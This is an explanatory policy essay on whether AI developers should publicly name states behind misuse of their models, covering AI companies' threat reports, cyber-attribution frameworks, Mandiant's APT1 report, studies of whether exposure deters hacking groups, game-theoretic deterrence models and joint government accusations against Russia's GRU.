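# Should AI Developers Publicly Attribute State Misuse of Their Models?

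## What it means to attribute misuse of an AI model to a state

Public attribution means saying openly who is responsible for a hostile digital operation, such as a break-in to a computer network or a propaganda campaign that relies on fake accounts. Governments and security firms have done this for about two decades, and companies that build AI models began doing so in early 2024. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now publish threat reports, in which they describe hostile activity they have seen and often say who they think was behind it. In some reports they name only a country of origin, while in others they name a government as the sponsor.

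When investigators at an AI company notice accounts whose users seem to work for a foreign state, the company must decide what to disclose. It can close the accounts and say nothing, or close them and privately warn the victims, the authorities of an affected country, or other companies whose products the same users abuse. It can also publish what happened, with or without naming a state.

Companies often combine these options. In October 2026, OpenAI banned two sets of accounts, one from Russia and one from Iran, gave information on both to the authorities, and named both countries in *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*. In a Russian case that August, Meta disrupted related activity on Facebook and Instagram after reviewing information from OpenAI, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*.

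All four options include banning the accounts, which already distinguishes a developer from an intelligence agency. An agency that discovers a hacking group can secretly watch it for months. A developer could also leave the accounts open, but the operators would then keep using its model for their work. Once the developer bans the accounts, the operators know that somebody noticed them, whatever the company later publishes.

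### From an account to a government

Asking who is "responsible" for a cyberattack can mean asking which machine it came from, which person or organisation carried it out, or which party is ultimately to blame. Herbert Lin, who studies cyber policy at Stanford University, separates these questions in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (2016) and illustrates them with an invented case. Someone takes control of a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from a computer in Arkansas whose owner, Karen, is eighty-four and knows nothing about the attack. George, a Chinese citizen who belongs to a Russian crime gang, hijacked her machine from Greece. The head of the gang, Sergey, is a close friend of Ivan, a senior officer in the FSB, Russia's security service. Two weeks before the attack, Ivan complained to Sergey over dinner about something going on at a Defense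 Department site in San Francisco, but they did not discuss hacking.

In Lin's story, investigators can trace the attack to Karen's computer with network logs and a subpoena to her internet provider, and malware on the computer may point them to Greece. They need a different kind of evidence to identify George, who had asked about the San Francisco site's security eight days before the attack, in a private Chinese forum that an American agency had infiltrated. Logs can't settle who is ultimately responsible. Lin thinks one could make a plausible case against Greece, China, the gang or Russia, and that without an agreed convention, choosing among them is a matter of policy and political judgement because it depends on motive and intent.

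For an AI developer, the lowest level is usually an account. Analysts commonly add the threat group as a level between the person and the government. A threat group is a set of operators tracked under one label because the same tools and habits keep turning up. The label alone does not identify a sponsor. Investigators do not have to work through the levels in order. In 2013 Mandiant, an American security firm, was highly confident that a group it called APT1 belonged to a Chinese army unit, but far less sure of the members' real names.

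In *Beyond Attribution*, Jason Healey (2012) of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argued that policymakers should start by asking who is to blame for an attack, and gave them a ten-step spectrum for answering. He wrote that analysts suffered from "attribution fixation", a belief that they could not say which nation was behind an attack until forensics had found the machines.

| Step | Name | What the government does |
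| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | State-prohibited | Helps to stop an attack by outsiders |
| 2 | State-prohibited-but-inadequate | Cooperates, but cannot stop the attack |
| 3 | State-ignored | Knows of the attack and declines to act |
| 4 | State-encouraged | Encourages the attackers as a matter of policy |
| 5 | State-shaped | Gives the attackers some support |
| 6 | State-coordinated | Coordinates them, for example by suggesting operational details |
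| 7 | State-ordered | Directs outsiders to attack on its behalf |
| 8 | State-rogue-conducted | Loses control of its own cyber forces, which attack |
| 9 | State-executed | Attacks with forces under its direct control |
| 10 | State-integrated | Attacks with its own forces and outsiders together |

The Arkansas part of Lin's story belongs at the first step, since the American government would surely help to shut down Karen's hijacked machine. *Publicly Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Egloff and Smeets, 2023) describes a real case near the other end. In April 2018, Dutch counter-intelligence officers caught four men from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, in a car near the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. The car held equipment for breaking into the organisation's network. The case was state-executed because state officers were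 carrying out the operation themselves.

Egloff and Smeets point out that a public accusation is harder to sustain further down the scale, because the government has less control over what happens and can deny involvement more easily. International law draws a line near the middle of the scale. Canada's 2022 statement of its position, reproduced by the CCDCOE (a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia), holds a state legally responsible for outsiders who act on its instruction or under its direction or control. Step 7 meets that test, but mere encouragement does not. Canada distinguishes this legal sense of attribution from technical identification and public denunciation, and adds that a state has no duty to publish the basis for an accusation.

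Everyday terms are less precise than the steps of the spectrum. interface's *Cyber red flags*, a policy paper from a European think tank, defines "state-backed" as everything from step 4 to step 10, so the term covers both a government that encourages patriotic hackers and one that uses its own officers. "State-sponsored", meaning directed or paid for by a government, is a stronger claim. The phrase "originating in Russia", which OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) uses for the accounts in the August case, is compatible with any of the ten steps.

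OpenAI seems to word its attributions carefully. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025), it wrote that some cases "likely had a Chinese origin", that one came "apparently" from the Philippines, and that others were "potentially linked" with Russia and Iran. In *Operation “Stop News”* (October 2025), it placed an influence operation (a covert effort to sway public opinion) in Russia and judged it consistent with the work of a marketing company. Saying that OpenAI "caught Russia" would greatly overstate what the company claimed.

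### What a developer can see

A developer sees a narrow part of the operation in detail, and how far up the levels it can get depends on that view. It has the prompts, uploaded files, the model's responses, account details and connection records. If the customer pays, it also has billing data like the data Lin notes internet providers hold on their subscribers. Even false details can help, since someone who invents registration data may repeat the same misspelling.

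OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two sets of accounts that likely came from the People's Republic of China (PRC). The users wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese and asked for comments in English. They connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location, because OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China. These details don't prove much, since people also write Simplified Chinese in Singapore and Seattle, and using a VPN mostly shows that somebody wanted to hide.

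The contents of the accounts were far more revealing. Users of one set asked ChatGPT for comic strips blaming data centres for higher electricity bills, and OpenAI then found the resulting comments and images on X, posted by accounts that were probably fake. The users also had ChatGPT polish their work reports, and they uploaded a document describing their strategy for influencing opinion and creating accounts that could escape detection. OpenAI concluded that they were likely staff of a private Chinese technology company working for provincial-level government clients. If so, the case falls around step 6 or 7 of Healey's spectrum, depending on what the clients asked for, which OpenAI did not report.

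Users in the other set asked for cartoons that showed President Trump but never Xi Jinping. One described the accounts he or she ran as a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated commenters, and the users' requests about protests and petitioners resembled the work of China's public security system. OpenAI made a less specific attribution here. It judged that the accounts were likely supporting activity aligned with the Communist Party's interests, but said it could not establish the operators' precise institutional affiliation.

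A social media platform would have seen the cartoons but not the instruction to leave out Xi. The developer has an advantage over platforms because it sees drafts, which show what users intend. In the October 2026 case, the Russian users mostly had ChatGPT write internal reports to a superior. Huo (2026) reported for NPR, in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, that this revealed information about campaigns nobody had previously attributed to Russia.

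Reports to a superior are also unreliable evidence, because the people who write them have an incentive to exaggerate their success. A developer that relies on them needs to check their claims against other sources. OpenAI did not know who the superior was, either. A developer can read a subordinate's messages without knowing whether the superior works for an intelligence service or a consultancy.

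In the same case, attribution at different levels of Lin's scheme leads to different parties. The Russians ran a front called the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the front hired local people, who did much of the research and apparently did not know they were working for a Russian operation. An investigator who started from the published articles would have identified real, named authors who were not to blame.

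The developer usually cannot see the rest of the operation. If a hacker asks a model for code, the developer has the code but normally cannot see the victim's network, so it may not know whether the hacker ever ran the code or what it did there. It also loses track of users who move to a competitor. OpenAI wrote in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) that "threat activity is seldom limited to one platform" and is not always limited to one AI model. The people behind "Stop News," for example, used other companies' tools to make videos for YouTube. After Anthropic published its espionage report in November 2025, there was a public dispute over how much evidence a developer should show before it names a state, given these gaps.

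### Reasons to name a state, and what changes for a company

In *Why Do States Publicly Attribute Cyber Intrusions?*, Egloff distinguishes establishing what happened from deliberately trying to influence how others interpret it, and he puts public attribution in the second category. Publicly naming a state is a political act with a purpose, so the decision to publish depends on whether naming is likely to achieve that purpose as well as on good evidence.

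Egloff and Max Smeets, a fellow researcher at ETH Zürich, drew up the most systematic list of such purposes. A government may want to set norms by marking some behaviour as unacceptable, or to coerce by deterring future attacks or stopping a current one. It may want to cause friction by making the exposed group spend time and money on new tools and on finding out how it was caught. It may also want to help defenders protect themselves, build a community of states that see the same threat, or raise its own credibility, since agencies compete for budgets and outsiders cannot otherwise observe how good they are at attribution. Egloff and Smeets wrote for governments and deliberately left out companies, which they expected to weigh different things. The list still applies to an AI developer, but the relative importance of each purpose changes considerably.

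Coercion is the purpose of public attribution that weakens most when a developer makes the accusation instead of a government. A government can follow an accusation with sanctions, indictments or expulsions. A developer can ban the accounts involved, but it does that whether or not it names the state, so naming adds only embarrassment. It is doubtful that embarrassment deters states, and people have argued about this since Mandiant's 2013 report.

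Public attribution also seems to create little friction for attackers. Egloff and Smeets expect the largest effect when a disclosure ruins expensive custom tools, and very little when the attackers used tools that anyone can get. A chatbot account is close to a tool that anyone can get. Exposed operators can also switch to open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers. OpenAI reported in 2026 that China's "cyber special operations" emphasise locally deployed Chinese models of this kind. Once an operator switches to one, their activity no longer appears in any developer's logs. This is an example of intelligence loss, in which a discloser can no longer observe people because they have learned how it saw them.

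Unlike accusations by states, a company's accusations cannot help build customary international law over time. A company can make a smaller contribution to norms by publicising its own terms of use and showing that it enforces them. Developers have the most to offer in helping defenders, because they can describe a method or share account details that other companies can search for. Much of that benefit doesn't depend on naming a state.

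A company's credibility deserves more suspicion than an agency's, partly because its threat reports also promote the safety team that wrote them. In June 2026 OpenAI was investigating accounts that attacked American data centres and, through what it judged to be a connected network on X, OpenAI itself. It was therefore assessing a campaign in which it was a target, and it found no sign that the campaign had spread beyond its own accounts.

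Egloff and Smeets group the factors that help or hinder an attribution under four headings: intelligence, severity, geopolitics and what follows the attribution. These factors were at their most favourable in the Dutch case. The Dutch could be highly certain because they had the men, their passports and a taxi receipt for a ride from the GRU's barracks to the airport. Going public also revealed almost nothing about their intelligence methods, because officers had caught the men in the street. If the Dutch had learned of the plan by hacking the GRU, the same press conference would have been much harder to hold. A developer is closer to that hypothetical, because its evidence comes from watching its users, and publishing the detail that would convince readers also shows the next operator what to avoid.

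Egloff and Smeets assess severity by who the attackers are, what they wanted and what they achieved. They doubt that espionage is a good occasion for setting norms, since most states spy, and they warn that some attackers would enjoy the publicity. A developer will often be dealing with a sinister plan that achieved almost nothing. OpenAI put the June 2026 campaigns in the lowest category of a scale that measures how far influence operations spread.

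A company can see little of the geopolitics that a public accusation might affect. In 2014 the United States unsealed charges against five Chinese military hackers while officials were preparing a summit with China, and according to Egloff and Smeets, this sped up talks on cybersecurity. They also note that an accusation can spoil a negotiation. A government can at least try to time its accusations, but a developer may not know that a negotiation is under way.

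The consequences of an accusation depend on preparation. The Dutch caught the GRU officers in April 2018 but said nothing publicly until October, and in the meantime they and the British lobbied other governments. On the day of the announcement, American prosecutors charged seven Russian officers, including the four from The Hague. Within another day, seventeen other states and two international organisations had lent their support. No AI company can organise such a response alone. A company that wants an accusation to have consequences beyond the ban has to take its evidence to a government first and accept that the government may ask it to wait.

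## Mandiant's 2013 report on a Chinese army unit, and whether exposure deters

The argument over whether exposure deters states goes back to Mandiant's *APT1* (2013). Companies hire Mandiant to investigate break-ins, and over seven years it had traced many of them to one group. It named the group APT1, after "advanced persistent threat", the industry's term for skilled intruders who keep returning to their targets. APT1 had stolen hundreds of terabytes of data, including blueprints, manufacturing processes, price lists and executives' email, from at least 141 organisations in 20 industries. It stayed inside a victim's network for about a year on average, and for almost five years in one case.

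In 2010 Mandiant wrote that the Chinese government might be authorising this kind of hacking, but that there was no way to determine how far it was involved. In 2013 it named a sponsor, Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army. Over two years its investigators had watched the intruders log in to their own attack servers 1,905 times from 832 internet addresses, 817 of them in China. In 97% of the logins, the intruder's computer used a keyboard setting for Simplified Chinese. The intruders also used a relay tool from 614 addresses, all but one of which belonged to four networks in Shanghai. Two of those networks serve the Pudong New Area, where Unit 61398 has a twelve-storey building. The unit requires its staff to know English and computer network operations, and China Telecom had installed special fibre-optic lines for it.

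A keyboard setting proves as little here as Simplified Chinese prompts do in OpenAI's cases. Mandiant's argument was that the location, the mission and the size of the operation all fitted one organisation. It conceded one other "unlikely" possibility, that a secret and well-funded group of mainland Chinese speakers was running the same kind of campaign right outside the unit's gates. Mandiant had no written order from a commander. It inferred that senior Communist Party members were directing the campaign from the fact that the army reports to a party commission. If Mandiant was right, APT1 belongs at step 9 of Healey's spectrum, "state-executed". China dismissed the report as "groundless," according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Massive cyberattacks from China?*

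Along with the accusation, Mandiant released more than 3,000 indicators of compromise, such as server addresses and file fingerprints, and described three of the unit's members by their online nicknames, including "UglyGorilla". It expected reprisals from China, and it expected many of its methods to work less well once the attackers knew about them. Mandiant said it hoped the report would "temporarily increase the costs" of the unit's operations, but it did not predict that China would stop spying.

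### What APT1 did next

Columbia SIPA's *The Impact of Information Disclosures on APT Operations* (2020), written by nine graduate students, reconstructs the months after Mandiant's report. The day after publication, someone in the group changed the registration details of five malicious web domains, four of which were in the report. The group abandoned much of its infrastructure and began to rebuild its tools. Mandiant saw it resume break-ins on 25 March, after a pause of 33 days, and return to its normal level of activity on 22 July, 153 days after the report. In March 2014 another security firm, ThreatConnect, found the group still using domains that researchers had already exposed.

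These dates come mostly from Mandiant, which was measuring the effect of its own report and could count only the attacks it recognised. If some operators had switched to unfamiliar tools, Mandiant would have recorded a pause while they carried on working, so the true interruption may have been shorter than 153 days.

In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five officers of the unit with stealing from American companies, including Westinghouse, U.S. Steel and Alcoa. After that, all activity that researchers could recognise as APT1 ended. The Columbia students think the exposure and the charges contributed to the group's disappearance, but that the army is more likely to have moved the staff, tools and targets to another organisation than to have dismissed hundreds of trained people.

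### The 2015 agreement and the dip in Chinese hacking

The charges may also have influenced Chinese policy. *Persistent Enforcement* (Hinck and Maurer, 2020) places them in a wider American campaign. In June 2014 Canadian police arrested Su Bin, a Chinese national who had helped military hackers find valuable files on American aircraft. Chinese officials reportedly took the arrest more seriously than the charges against the five officers, whom no American court could reach. By August 2015 the United States was also preparing sanctions. That September, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither country would use hacking to steal trade secrets to benefit its companies. Security firms then reported a large drop in Chinese theft from American companies.

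The timing of the drop doesn't fit well with the agreement as its cause. The security firm FireEye reported in 2016 that Chinese activity had been declining since mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents met. The decline began at about the time the United States brought its charges, but several changes were also under way inside China. Xi was centralising the military's cyber units, a process that ended in a new Strategic Support Force. The army's hackers then concentrated on military targets, while political and economic spying moved to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Xi was also running an anti-corruption campaign, which threatened army hackers who stole for money on the side. These changes could have reduced the hacking that researchers traced to the army even without any exposure from abroad.

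In late 2017 and early 2018 researchers reported that Chinese theft of trade secrets was rising again, and some attributed this to the ministry's larger role. In December 2018 the United States charged two hackers linked to the ministry over a twelve-year campaign and accused China of breaking the agreement. American pressure therefore reduced theft for about three years at most. That would matter a great deal to a company with secrets to protect, but Mandiant's report was only one part of the pressure. China made its concession after criminal charges, an arrest and a threat of sanctions, none of which a private company can bring about alone.

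### What other exposed groups did

To see whether APT1 was typical, the Columbia students chose well-known groups from several countries and made a timeline of each group's attacks and every significant disclosure about it. They left out disclosures that contained only domain names, addresses or file fingerprints, because attackers can easily replace these. They then interviewed people in industry, government and academia to check whether pauses in activity were related to the disclosures. The study's summary refers to nine groups, but the study lists and examines eight, one of which is purely criminal.

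| Group | Probable sponsor | What followed exposure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| APT1 | Chinese army | Paused for 33 days in 2013; recognisable activity ended after the 2014 charges |
| APT10 | Chinese Ministry of State Security | Paused for seven to ten weeks in 2017; activity ended after the 2018 charges |
| APT33 | Iran, probably through a proxy | Carried on; its pauses did not match the disclosures |
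| APT34 | Iran, probably through a proxy | Survived over 25 major reports; a large leak stopped it for eight to ten weeks |
| APT38 | North Korean intelligence | Carried on after the 2018 charges |
| APT28 | Russian military intelligence (GRU) | Paused after the 2018 charges and resumed within months |
| APT29 | Russian foreign or domestic intelligence | Carried on; left taunts for American investigators in its malware |
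| Cobalt | None (criminal) | Carried on |

The students concluded that disclosure had "unequivocally failed" if its aim was to deter similar behaviour. If the aim was to slow the groups down, it had some success, since several paused, though generally for not much more than two months. Even the most carefully prepared report had a short effect. In 2017 the consultancy PwC and the defence company BAE Systems exposed APT10's campaign against firms that manage other companies' computer systems. PwC coordinated the release with victims and other security firms so that they could remove the hackers from the victims' networks together. About ten weeks later APT10 was back at normal capacity.

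Only the two Chinese groups disappeared. The students suggest that the Chinese government cares about its reputation with foreign investors, whereas Russia may enjoy looking powerful and North Korea has few relationships left to lose. They also note that reports became less effective from about 2014, when groups began developing new tools continuously and so had replacements ready.

These results may be biased in both directions. The students picked notorious groups that had been the subject of many reports, and a group that quit after a single exposure would never have become notorious. This probably makes disclosure look less effective than it is. Disclosure looks more effective than it is if a group's label disappears but the same people are working under a new one. The study covered eight groups and didn't compare them with similar groups that nobody exposed, so it can't show how large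 either bias is.

The members of an exposed Iranian group likely returned under a new name. *Disclosure Does Little to Dissuade Cyber Spies*, in Dark Reading, describes a 2019 BAE Systems review of how groups behaved after exposure. The Iranian group, known as Operation Cleaver, stopped operating after a report in late 2014. BAE's leading theory, which it could not confirm, was that the members dispersed, spent nearly a year rebuilding, and came back in autumn 2015 as OilRig. OilRig is another name for APT34, the group in the table that survived more than 25 major reports.

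BAE also found that APT10 became more careful after 2017, separating its campaigns by tools, targets and infrastructure so that researchers who found one could not easily trace the others. This took the group some effort, but it also made some of its activity harder for defenders to see. Retaliation was rare, but an Iranian group called Charming Kitten impersonated ClearSky, the security firm that had exposed it, and one of ClearSky's researchers. Saher Naumaan, an analyst at BAE, thought groups no longer felt they had to disappear because governments regard espionage as normal.

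### What criminal charges add

Criminal charges should deter better than a company's report, because they threaten named people with prison. Hinck and Maurer found at least 24 American cases against 93 foreigners whose hacking or online influence work the government linked, or appeared to link, to a state. Police had arrested only 6% of the people charged. They concluded that the consequences of charges did not appear serious enough to make states stop.

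They saw more promise in the effect on individuals, who can no longer travel safely and may become less useful to their employers. After the Dutch, the British and the Americans named several GRU officers in 2018, investigators at Bellingcat used the names to find 305 people in a vehicle register who were probably GRU staff too. Charges can also have an effect when they don't mention a state. In November 2017 prosecutors charged three employees of a Chinese company, Boyusec, without alleging that the government was behind them, and Boyusec disbanded within a month. Outside researchers had already linked the company to the Ministry of State Security, but the United States had left China room to deny the link.

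Machtiger (2022), in *Deconstructing the U.S. Policy of Indicting Malicious State Cyber Actors*, counted about fifteen indictments of state-affiliated hackers, compared with 155 known operations between 2005 and 2020 in which a state was suspected of hacking American targets. Some indictments covered several operations, but a hacker working for a state could still reasonably expect never to be indicted. Supporters of the policy argued that charges provide trustworthy attribution, vindicate victims and lay the groundwork for sanctions. Critics replied that accusations without consequences had emboldened the attackers. Machtiger criticized both sides for arguing about indictments in general, when the effect might depend on who the hackers were, what they wanted and whom they attacked.

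*Facing the Faceless Adversaries*, a UCLA doctoral dissertation, presents evidence from Chinese, North Korean, Iranian and Russian cases that charges without arrests can deter hackers who seek status, because being labeled criminals deprives them of it, but tend not to deter hackers who seek profit. It also acknowledges that earlier data had not rigorously proved that charges reduced attacks.

### When better attribution strengthens deterrence

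*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) uses game theory to show that a state will not always attack less when its victims get better at identifying it. The model has several potential attackers and one defender. At most one attacker gets an opportunity to attack, and the defender then sees a signal that may lead her to perceive an attack that never happened, miss a real one, or blame the wrong attacker.

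Each attacker knows his gain from attacking, *x*, measured against the cost of suffering retaliation, which the model sets at 1. He attacks if

*x* > Σ [P(signal if he attacks) − P(signal if nobody attacks)] × P(retaliation against him after that signal)

where Σ means adding up over all the possible signals. The right-hand side is the extra risk of punishment that he takes on by attacking. False alarms reduce this extra risk, because a state that may suffer retaliation even when it is innocent gains less from staying innocent. The defender, for her part, retaliates if her benefit from punishing the right party, measured against the cost of punishing the wrong one, is greater than the probability that her suspect is innocent.

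So attackers affect one another even if they never communicate. If North Korea attacks more often, the defender will suspect it more after any attack and suspect everyone else less, which gives the others a reason to attack more. American officials say the GRU used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. Wolitzky told MIT News that a country that always retaliates against Russia and China lets North Korea and Iran attack with impunity.

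Baliga and colleagues proved that reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence. Detecting more attacks does too, as long as the defender identifies the new ones correctly or detection improves independently of identification. Deterrence also improves if the defender misses an attack that she would otherwise have blamed on the wrong party.

Better evidence can also backfire. In one of the paper's examples, North Korea's gain from an attack is a third of its loss from retaliation, and the United States retaliates only if it is at least 50% sure. An attack produces suspicious traffic from North Korean servers three-quarters of the time, but such traffic also appears a quarter of the time when nobody has attacked. In equilibrium, North Korea takes a quarter of its opportunities to attack, and the United States retaliates two-thirds of the time when it sees suspicious traffic.

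American analysts then discover a snippet of code that only North Koreans use. They can find it in a quarter of attacks, and when they do, they are certain that North Korea is responsible. But suspicious traffic without the snippet is now weaker evidence than before, because it follows only half of all attacks. The United States becomes more reluctant to act on such traffic and retaliates only a third of the time. In the model's solution with these numbers, North Korea now attacks at a third of its opportunities instead of a quarter.

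Detecting more attacks can be even worse if it is hard to tell who launched them. In another example, Israel attacks Iran at 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50%. Iran then learns to detect Israeli attacks that it used to miss, but these look Saudi. Iran can no longer trust evidence against Saudi Arabia and stops retaliating based on it, so the Saudis attack more. Their attacks sometimes look Israeli, which makes Iran doubt its evidence against Israel too. In the new equilibrium, both countries attack at every opportunity and Iran never retaliates.

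These results depend on the defender being able to do real harm. In the model, if an attacker's gain exceeds its full loss from retaliation, it attacks no matter how good the attribution is. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022), in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, modeled a defender that can advertise its ability to retaliate, and found that this can sometimes deter an attacker. A company that can only publish a report has little ability to retaliate, and so little to advertise.

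Many states also work through proxies, such as contractors or criminals, so that they can deny involvement. Justin Canfil's 2022 model suggests that this stops benefiting states if victims hold them responsible anyway. But victims may be unable to do so effectively. According to Chatham House (2026), few rules of international law apply directly to non-state actors, and the means of enforcing the law against states are limited, which is part of why Russia uses proxies. The two Iranian groups that Columbia examined, both probably proxies, also continued operating after many reports on them.

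### What carries over to an AI developer

An invented example shows why the distinction between deterrence and friction matters so much to a company. Suppose a state spies if

gain > (chance of being named × penalty for being named) + friction

and that the gain is 100, the penalty 10 and the friction 20. With a 0.2 chance of being named, spying costs the state 2 + 20 = 22. If investigators improve so much that the chance rises to 0.9, the cost is 9 + 20 = 29. All that work has added 7 to the state's costs, and spying is still well worth it. To deter the state at a 0.9 chance of being named, the penalty would have to be about 89. The numbers are illustrative, but the low penalty is consistent with how Russia, North Korea and Iran have behaved after exposure. Naming would still make a difference to an operation that was barely worthwhile, for example one with a gain of 25.

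A developer has no good way to raise the penalty, but the bans it already imposes add friction without naming anybody. In the example, raising friction from 20 to 30 would hurt the state more than the whole improvement in attribution did. A single ban is unlikely to achieve that much, because an account is far easier to replace than APT1's custom malware and servers were. Whether and how quickly banned operators return is therefore a better measure of a ban's effect than the publicity it receives.

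Operators should face more friction if several companies act at once, since they can't then simply move to a competitor. PwC's work on APT10 is the closest precedent, and it was effective because the hackers' removal was coordinated across many networks. The Columbia students advised security firms to keep publishing what defenders need, but also to look for ways to share information privately. An AI developer could follow this advice by giving account details to its competitors before it bans anyone.

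## Joint government accusations, and whether naming builds norms

Naming a state could be worthwhile even if it never deters that state. If many governments condemn the same kind of attack, other countries may come to treat it as off limits. Groups of governments have made joint accusations since 2018 partly for this reason. Three of the best known blamed the GRU for the destructive NotPetya malware, the attempted break-in at the chemical weapons organisation (OPCW) in The Hague, and attacks on websites in Georgia.

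### Three accusations against the GRU

NotPetya broke out in Ukraine in June 2017. It posed as ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, but its purpose was disruption, and it spread to companies across Europe, including Russian ones. Ukraine's security service soon blamed Russia, which denied it. In February 2018, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence as the "Five Eyes", blamed Russia too. According to EuRepoC (2023), a European database of cyber incidents, Denmark, Lithuania and Estonia also blamed Russia, while Norway, Latvia, Sweden and Finland issued statements of support.

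The accusers published almost no evidence. The UK government's *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks* said the Russian military was "almost certainly" responsible but did not explain how officials knew. The security firm Sophos noted that nobody had offered technical evidence beyond the fact that the malware seemed to target Ukraine. Detailed allegations came only in October 2020, when American prosecutors charged six GRU officers over NotPetya and other attacks, as Baram recounts in *Indicting Russia's Most Destructive Cyberwar Unit*. The British and American statements were also vague about which rule Russia had broken, and neither cited a law. The British complained of "continued disregard for Ukrainian sovereignty", and the White House statement, reprinted in The Cipher Brief's *Sanctions for NotPetya?*, called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate".

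The Dutch showed far more evidence in October 2018. They had the passports, the taxi receipt, the equipment from the car and a phone that had first connected through a mast next to GRU headquarters four days before the Dutch caught the men, The Independent reported. In the Dutch Ministry of Defence's letter to parliament, *Disruption of a GRU cyber operation in The Hague* (2018), the minister added that the GRU had used the same equipment in Brazil, Switzerland and Malaysia. Britain joined the Dutch announcement, and the other four Five Eyes members also issued statements, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (2018).

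On the same day, British officials accused the GRU of a "flagrant violation of international law" in the UK government's *UK exposes Russian cyber attacks*. They listed operations ranging from the hack of the US Democratic National Committee (DNC) to the theft of emails from a small British television station, but did not specify which rule any of them had broken. The Dutch endorsed the British conclusion in milder terms, calling such operations "at odds with the international rule of law". Their own complaint was narrower and concerned the Netherlands' duty, as host of the chemical weapons organisation, to let it work safely.

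On 28 October 2019, hackers attacked thousands of Georgian websites, defacing many of them, and knocked a television station off the air. Nearly four months later, Georgia, Britain, the United States and others blamed the GRU's Unit 74455, which they also held responsible for NotPetya. Just Security's *Russian Cyber Attacks Against Georgia, Public Attributions and Sovereignty in Cyberspace* counts statements from more than 20 countries and the European Union, though France and Germany did not issue their own. Nobody published evidence, but Britain said the GRU was at least 95% likely to be responsible.

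Most of these governments again avoided naming a law. The Dutch government's *The Netherlands considers Russia’s GRU responsible for cyber attacks against Georgia* (2020) cited the norms of responsible state behaviour agreed at the United Nations, which are not binding. Georgia and the Czech Republic went further and called the attack a violation of sovereignty. Britain told Russia to respect international law, although the British attorney general had argued in 2018 that it contained no rule protecting sovereignty in cyberspace. Russia dismissed the accusations as "unsubstantiated and politically motivated".

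Governments form these coalitions partly to make up for the evidence they withhold. Jeremy Wright, the British attorney general, said that if more states took part in attribution, "we can be more certain of the assessment". That is true only if the states investigate separately. The Czech foreign ministry admitted in a tweet, which Agenda.ge reproduced, that it had no primary forensic evidence about Georgia and was relying on its allies. If twenty governments rely on the same two or three intelligence services, their statements are only about as strong as evidence as two or three statements would be. They are a stronger sign of political will, which matters if the aim is to build a norm.

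### How an accusation is supposed to make a norm

Naming and shaming usually relies on an existing rule. A government accused of torture will deny the facts or dispute how the rule applies, but it won't defend torture. Finnemore and Hollis, in *Beyond Naming and Shaming* (2020), point out that accusations of hacking have not obviously produced much shame. Accused states deny the charge or decline to comment, and carry on. According to law professor Kristen Eichensehr's review in Jotwell, Finnemore and Hollis explain this by noting that the rules for cyberspace are often unclear or disputed, so there is no settled standard for the accused to have violated.

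Finnemore and Hollis therefore call an accusation an "opening bid". The accuser describes an operation and proposes, often only by implication, that nobody should do such things. Other states may accept the proposal, accept it only for some situations, or reject it, and their responses may or may not produce a norm. A norm could eventually become customary international law, which arises when states generally behave in a certain way because they believe the law requires it. Repeated accusations would start as a habit and later count as evidence of that belief.

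Egloff similarly argues that, in the medium term, an accusation shows like-minded states, and states that dislike publicity, which conduct to avoid when they build their own hacking forces. In the long term it can clarify the law, but only if governments state which rule the attacker broke. On this view, Russia's disregard for the accusations matters less than whether third countries took them up.

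The evidence that naming builds norms among third countries is mixed. Thirteen states, including Ukraine, accused Russia or backed the accusation over NotPetya, and more than 20 countries did so over Georgia. But vague statements are easy to join. The accusers also objected to NotPetya because it was indiscriminate, to the operation in The Hague because of its target, and to the attacks on Georgia because they violated its sovereignty. It's hard to build a record of agreement when each accusation proposes a new rule. The GRU does not seem to have accepted any of these rules either, since its Unit 74455 attacked Georgia about 20 months after the NotPetya statements.

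The Georgian case did at least prompt some legal views. The Just Security article on Georgia points out that the attack was not a use of force and probably did not coerce Georgia enough to count as unlawful intervention. Unless sovereignty is itself a binding rule, Russia may have broken no law, and Georgia would have had no legal basis for countermeasures. France, Germany and the Netherlands had already argued that cyberattacks can violate sovereignty, and the article suggests that Georgia and the Czech Republic might be taking the same position. If so, their brief statements probably did more to develop the law than the condemnations of "reckless" behaviour.

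The idea of an opening bid helps to explain why Egloff and Smeets doubt that espionage is a good occasion to set norms. A state that calls spying unlawful proposes a rule it does not intend to follow, and custom depends on what states do as well as what they say. The Dutch avoided this problem by objecting to the choice of target. The 2015 agreement between Obama and Xi also avoided it, by not restricting ordinary spying.

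### How much proof an accuser owes

In 2015 a group of government experts at the United Nations agreed that "accusations of organizing and implementing wrongful acts brought against States should be substantiated". They did not specify how much evidence is enough, or whether the accuser must publish it. China and Russia have insisted on substantiation ever since. CCDCOE lists ten countries, including the United States, Britain, France and Germany, that share Canada's view that accusers need not publish their evidence.

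Governments vary widely in how they publicly attribute cyber operations. Rupp and Paulus (2023), in *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, compared 164 public accusations: 109 by the United States, 32 by Germany, 17 by Australia and 6 by Japan. Only some mentioned evidence, and only a few included a confidence level. Rupp and Paulus found that states have no shared understanding of how to make such accusations responsibly.

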